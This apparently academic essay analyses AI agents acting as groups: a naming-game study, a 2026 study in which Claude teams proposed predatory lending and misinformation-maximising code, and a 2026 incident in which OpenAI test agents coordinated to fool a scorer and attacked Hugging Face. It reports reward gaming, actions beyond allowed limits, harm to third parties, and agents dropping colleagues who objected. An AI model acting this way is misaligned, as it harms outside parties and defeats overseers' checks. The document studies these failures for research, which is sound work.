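Once a population has settled on "gay", nearly every agent chooses "gay" nearly every time. The group's choice therefore matches what its members choose now but goes against the bias they had before they interacted.

The earlier attitude is the obvious one for a developer to use, because a test of a single model measures it. A large gap between that attitude and the group's choice suggests that the test missed something. The later attitude seems more appropriate for the Pareto condition, which concerns what the members want at the time. But using it makes the condition easy to satisfy, since a group can pass by persuading its members to agree, as the swarm that attacked Hugging Face may have done.

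In the naming game, interaction changed the agents' memories, and presumably their expectations about other agents, but not their instruction to earn points. An agent that switches from "straight" to "gay" because everyone else says "gay" is like a driver who keeps left in Britain and right in France, with the same aim of avoiding collisions. In the swarm, by contrast, contact with other agents may have changed what each agent was willing to do, which is closer to a change of goals.

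A researcher could test whether interaction changed an agent's own preference or only its expectations of others by taking an agent from a population that has settled on a convention and asking it to choose a word for a new population that it will never meet. Others' expectations would then give it no reason to keep the old convention. If it returns to its original bias, the interaction probably changed only what it expected of others. If it still picks the convention, it may have come to favour the word itself. Clearing the agent's memory would be a worse test, because the model with an empty memory will give its original answer whatever the interaction did.

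## Teams of AI agents that choose differently from a single agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the work of teams of language models with that of a single copy of the same model on 12 business tasks in which the most profitable course would harm people. These decisions had more at stake than those in the naming game, where an agent earned the same points whichever word won. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models.

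### Consultants and programmers

Ten of the tasks take place in a simulated consultancy. Each starts with a client's request, modelled on conduct that led a US federal agency to act against a company, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. Managers, specialists and interns email one another, and a communication director writes the final proposal. The single agent gets the same request and a list of the roles, and simulates a discussion among them before writing its proposal. This makes it less likely that any difference between the team and the single agent comes from role-playing alone.

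Seven language models from different companies grade each proposal for business value and for ethics, scoring both from 0 to 1. The ethics criteria are adapted from Claude's constitution, which Anthropic trains its models to follow, so a low ethics score means the proposal departs from Anthropic's own standard.

In the other two tasks, a project manager divides a programming job among several coders, who approve one another's work. One team builds a system that recommends 50 news articles and is meant to attract as many views as possible, but false articles tend to get more views. The other builds a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers can run the finished program and count the false articles or missed cases, so they don't need graders.

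On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. The gap was especially wide in a task about loans. A bank asks how to earn more from consumer lending, and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of minorities who refinance or pay late fees. The single agent refused to target these customers and proposed programmes to improve their finances instead. The team proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and steering them towards repeated refinancing, with paperwork to satisfy regulators. Shen and colleagues report these scores:

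| Loan task | Business | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Team | 0.8 | 0.35 |

Single agents refuse more often, and a refusal earns a high ethics score, but this explains only part of the gap. Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the original seven-point ethics scale with refusals included, and 2.27 points higher without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters weren't ethicists, but their ratings make it unlikely that the automated graders alone produced the gap.

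### Divided tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues trace the difference to how the teams divided their work and handled objections. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, simply did them. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected and then stopped writing to them. The final proposal therefore drew mostly on the work of agents that had gone along with the request.

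In one run of the news task, the team's documentation said that the system should limit misinformation, but a different agent wrote the code that ranked the articles. It gave each article a score of

$$0.7 \times \text{misinformation} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}$$

and put the highest scores first. With a confidence of 0.9, an article rated 0.9 for misinformation scores 0.90, and one rated 0.1 scores only 0.34. As a result, 88 per cent of the team's recommendations were false, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. The team's articles also attracted 4.1 million views, against 2.7 million for the single agent's.

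The agent that wrote the formula may have misunderstood its job, since the formula would make sense in a tool that lists suspicious articles for a moderator to check. These results alone therefore don't show that the team valued views over truth. The client had also asked for less than 5 per cent misinformation, so the team was failing at its assigned task. In another run, however, an agent deliberately devised a strategy that maximised misinformation. A second agent approved it, although its own ranking method was more balanced.

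These explanations refer to what each member was told to do, what it could see and how it responded to the others. They resemble the explanation of the earlier case, in which the safety agent and the budget agent together released an update that both opposed. The evidence for them comes mainly from reading transcripts, but an experiment could test them directly by giving every member the whole request, or by preventing agents from dropping objectors from their emails. Adding reviewers may not be enough, since reviewers in the software teams tended to run existing tests and then approve the work.

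### Different structures and models

Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, varying their hierarchy, their mix of roles and who could email whom. These changes had little effect, but consultancies with a smaller share of agents instructed to ignore ethics scored higher on ethics and lower on business, as one would expect if a team's aims came from its members.

The choice of model made a large difference. The table below gives the average score of teams minus that of single agents:

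| | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both single agents and teams became more cautious by about the same amount, so the gap remained.

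As in the naming game, tests of single agents were a poor guide to how the group behaved. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the average ethics score rose by 0.066 for single agents and by 0.504 for teams. Single agents already scored high, so they had little room to improve. Still, a developer who tested only single agents would have found the two models similar and missed a large difference between their teams.

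Sonnet 4, another Claude model, showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, because its single agents also scored low on ethics. Teams of GPT-5-mini often did worse than single agents at business, partly because their members couldn't format emails correctly. All five models date from 2025. The results show that a team can behave worse than a single copy of the same model, but they don't show that teams generally do.

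### What a unanimity test would require

The study compares a team with a single agent that does the whole job, but the unanimity test compares the team's choice with what its members want the team to do. An agent that would refuse the loan request when working alone might be content with the final proposal when working as a financial analyst on the team.

To look for a Pareto violation, a researcher could privately ask each member whether the team should submit its own proposal or a more cautious one. Members would need to keep their roles and memories, which may affect their preferences. The researcher would also have to repeat the question with the order of the proposals reversed. If every member preferred the cautious proposal, the researcher could then let the team choose between the two, in case it had missed the cautious one only because nobody suggested it.

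The communication director's answer matters most. If it prefers the proposal it wrote, there is no violation, whatever the others prefer. If it prefers the cautious proposal, it may have compiled its colleagues' contributions without judging the result, which would again be a failure of coordination.

A separate experiment could test whether a team pursues profit as an agent would. The researcher could change the bank's figures so that fair loans to all customers are the most profitable option. A team with profit as its goal should then switch to those loans, even if the researcher replaces some of its members. If the team still targets poorer customers, it is probably just following the wording of the request.

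### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skills and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on other AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, and they warn that these AI readers may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

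Because of an oversight, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of that model.

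Some of the agents' behaviour looks like the work of a single group agent. They divided up projects, assigned owners to shared files and let one another veto risky steps. In one team, the owner of a file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later returned and accepted the replacement. This response is close to what Pettit means by purposive flexibility, at least for this small team. At other times coordination broke down, as when one agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none arrived.

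Much of the same evidence also fits a crowd of copies with the same goal. The agents with impossible tasks all needed a way around the scorer, and many were looking for one on their own before they discovered the others. Some inventions appeared more than once. The founder of the main message board didn't know that agents had set up another one about five hours earlier, and two agents apparently came up with personal mailboxes independently. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

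A few initiators may also have drawn in many followers. One coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face only after one of them found a way in. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent soon joined the attack. However, the classifier labelled only 25 of the 100 joiners as acting on an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have joined because they learned that another agent had succeeded.

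### Shared weights as a common cause

Agents with the same weights and similar prompts tend to act alike even if they never interact. The weights and the prompt are then a common cause of their behaviour, just as rain can make people in different towns open their umbrellas. Write $W$ for the weights and the prompt together, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ for what two isolated copies do. If each copy's answer varies randomly and independently of the other's, then

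$$P(A_1, A_2 \mid W) = P(A_1 \mid W)\,P(A_2 \mid W).$$

Someone who doesn't know how the model usually behaves will still see a connection between the two answers. Suppose an observer thinks the model is equally likely to be one that agrees to a request 90 per cent of the time or one that agrees 10 per cent of the time. At first, the observer expects any copy to agree with a probability of 50 per cent. After one copy agrees, the probability for the next rises to

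$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

The two answers share about 0.32 bits of information, although the copies have had no contact. Once the observer knows the model's usual rate, one copy's answer gives no further information about the other's.

The high rate of participation in the attack therefore doesn't show that the agents influenced one another. If each copy had a 90 per cent chance of joining once it learned of the opportunity, about 90 per cent would join without any peer pressure. But the agents learned of the opportunity from one another, so comparing them with isolated copies wouldn't separate the effect of the information from the effect of peers. A better experiment would have three conditions: a copy working alone, a copy alone with a neutral document that contains the same information, and a copy among live peers. If 5, 40 and 90 per cent joined, respectively, information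 would account for 35 percentage points and the presence of peers for another 50. The 50-point increase would support Anderson's first description of the incident, that contact with the swarm made each agent behave worse.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) used similar controls on a smaller scale in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. They compared a model that answered factual and other test questions alone with the same model after it had read five peers' opinions. With five honest peers, the model generally did as well as it had alone or slightly better. Most models' accuracy held up when one or two peers argued for a wrong answer but collapsed when three did. Since the model and the questions stayed the same, the misleading opinions must have caused the decline.

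Ko and colleagues also replaced the misleading peers with other models. In several tasks, a larger model from the same family misled the main agent more than GPT-4o did, perhaps because its way of arguing was more familiar. Shared training may therefore make copies more persuasive to one another as well as more alike. Replacing half of a swarm with a different model would change both how alike the agents are and how easily they persuade one another, so a researcher would also need to run the replacements alone.

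### What the published reports can test

The different readings of the Hugging Face incident can overlap. Hobbes's company is a group agent with one initiator and many followers, for instance, and copies with the same goal could also form a group agent. In their simplest forms, though, they lead to different predictions:

| Change | One group agent | Copies with the same goal | Initiators and followers |
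|---|---|---|---|
| Copies work alone with the same information | Few attack | Most attack | A few attack |
| The coordinators disappear | Others take over their roles | Each agent carries on separately | The attack fades |
| Some members no longer benefit | They keep working for the group | They stop | They continue while others lead |

The published reports allow only a partial comparison between the group and isolated copies. The transcripts show that many agents tried to cheat before they made contact with each other, which suggests that this goal came from their shared training and circumstances, not from the group. But METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the message board. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model, so METR couldn't test how many isolated copies, given the same information, would have attacked Hugging Face.

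Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons, and by then all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, as one would expect if the other agents were followers. But many ordinary members had stopped too, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer, so the fall is not clean evidence that the others depended on the coordinators. By 13 July, a new coordinator was organising some of the remaining agents, who had returned to an earlier project. This fits the group-agent reading better, although an ambitious individual could also have stepped in.

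Nobody changed the agents' incentives, but some agents had less to lose than others. Many that risked their own tasks to gather information for the group believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated, then agreed to take the risk after deciding that its own chance of success might already be close to zero. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment withdrew its own attempt because it estimated the risk to its task at more than 10 per cent. These agents still took their own goals into account.

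The agents' willingness to help one another may also come from their shared training. A researcher told METR that this training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. If each copy has learned to help any agent that asks, even large sacrifices are weak evidence of a shared goal. Researchers could test this by asking an isolated copy to risk its own task to help an unfamiliar agent with an unrelated one.
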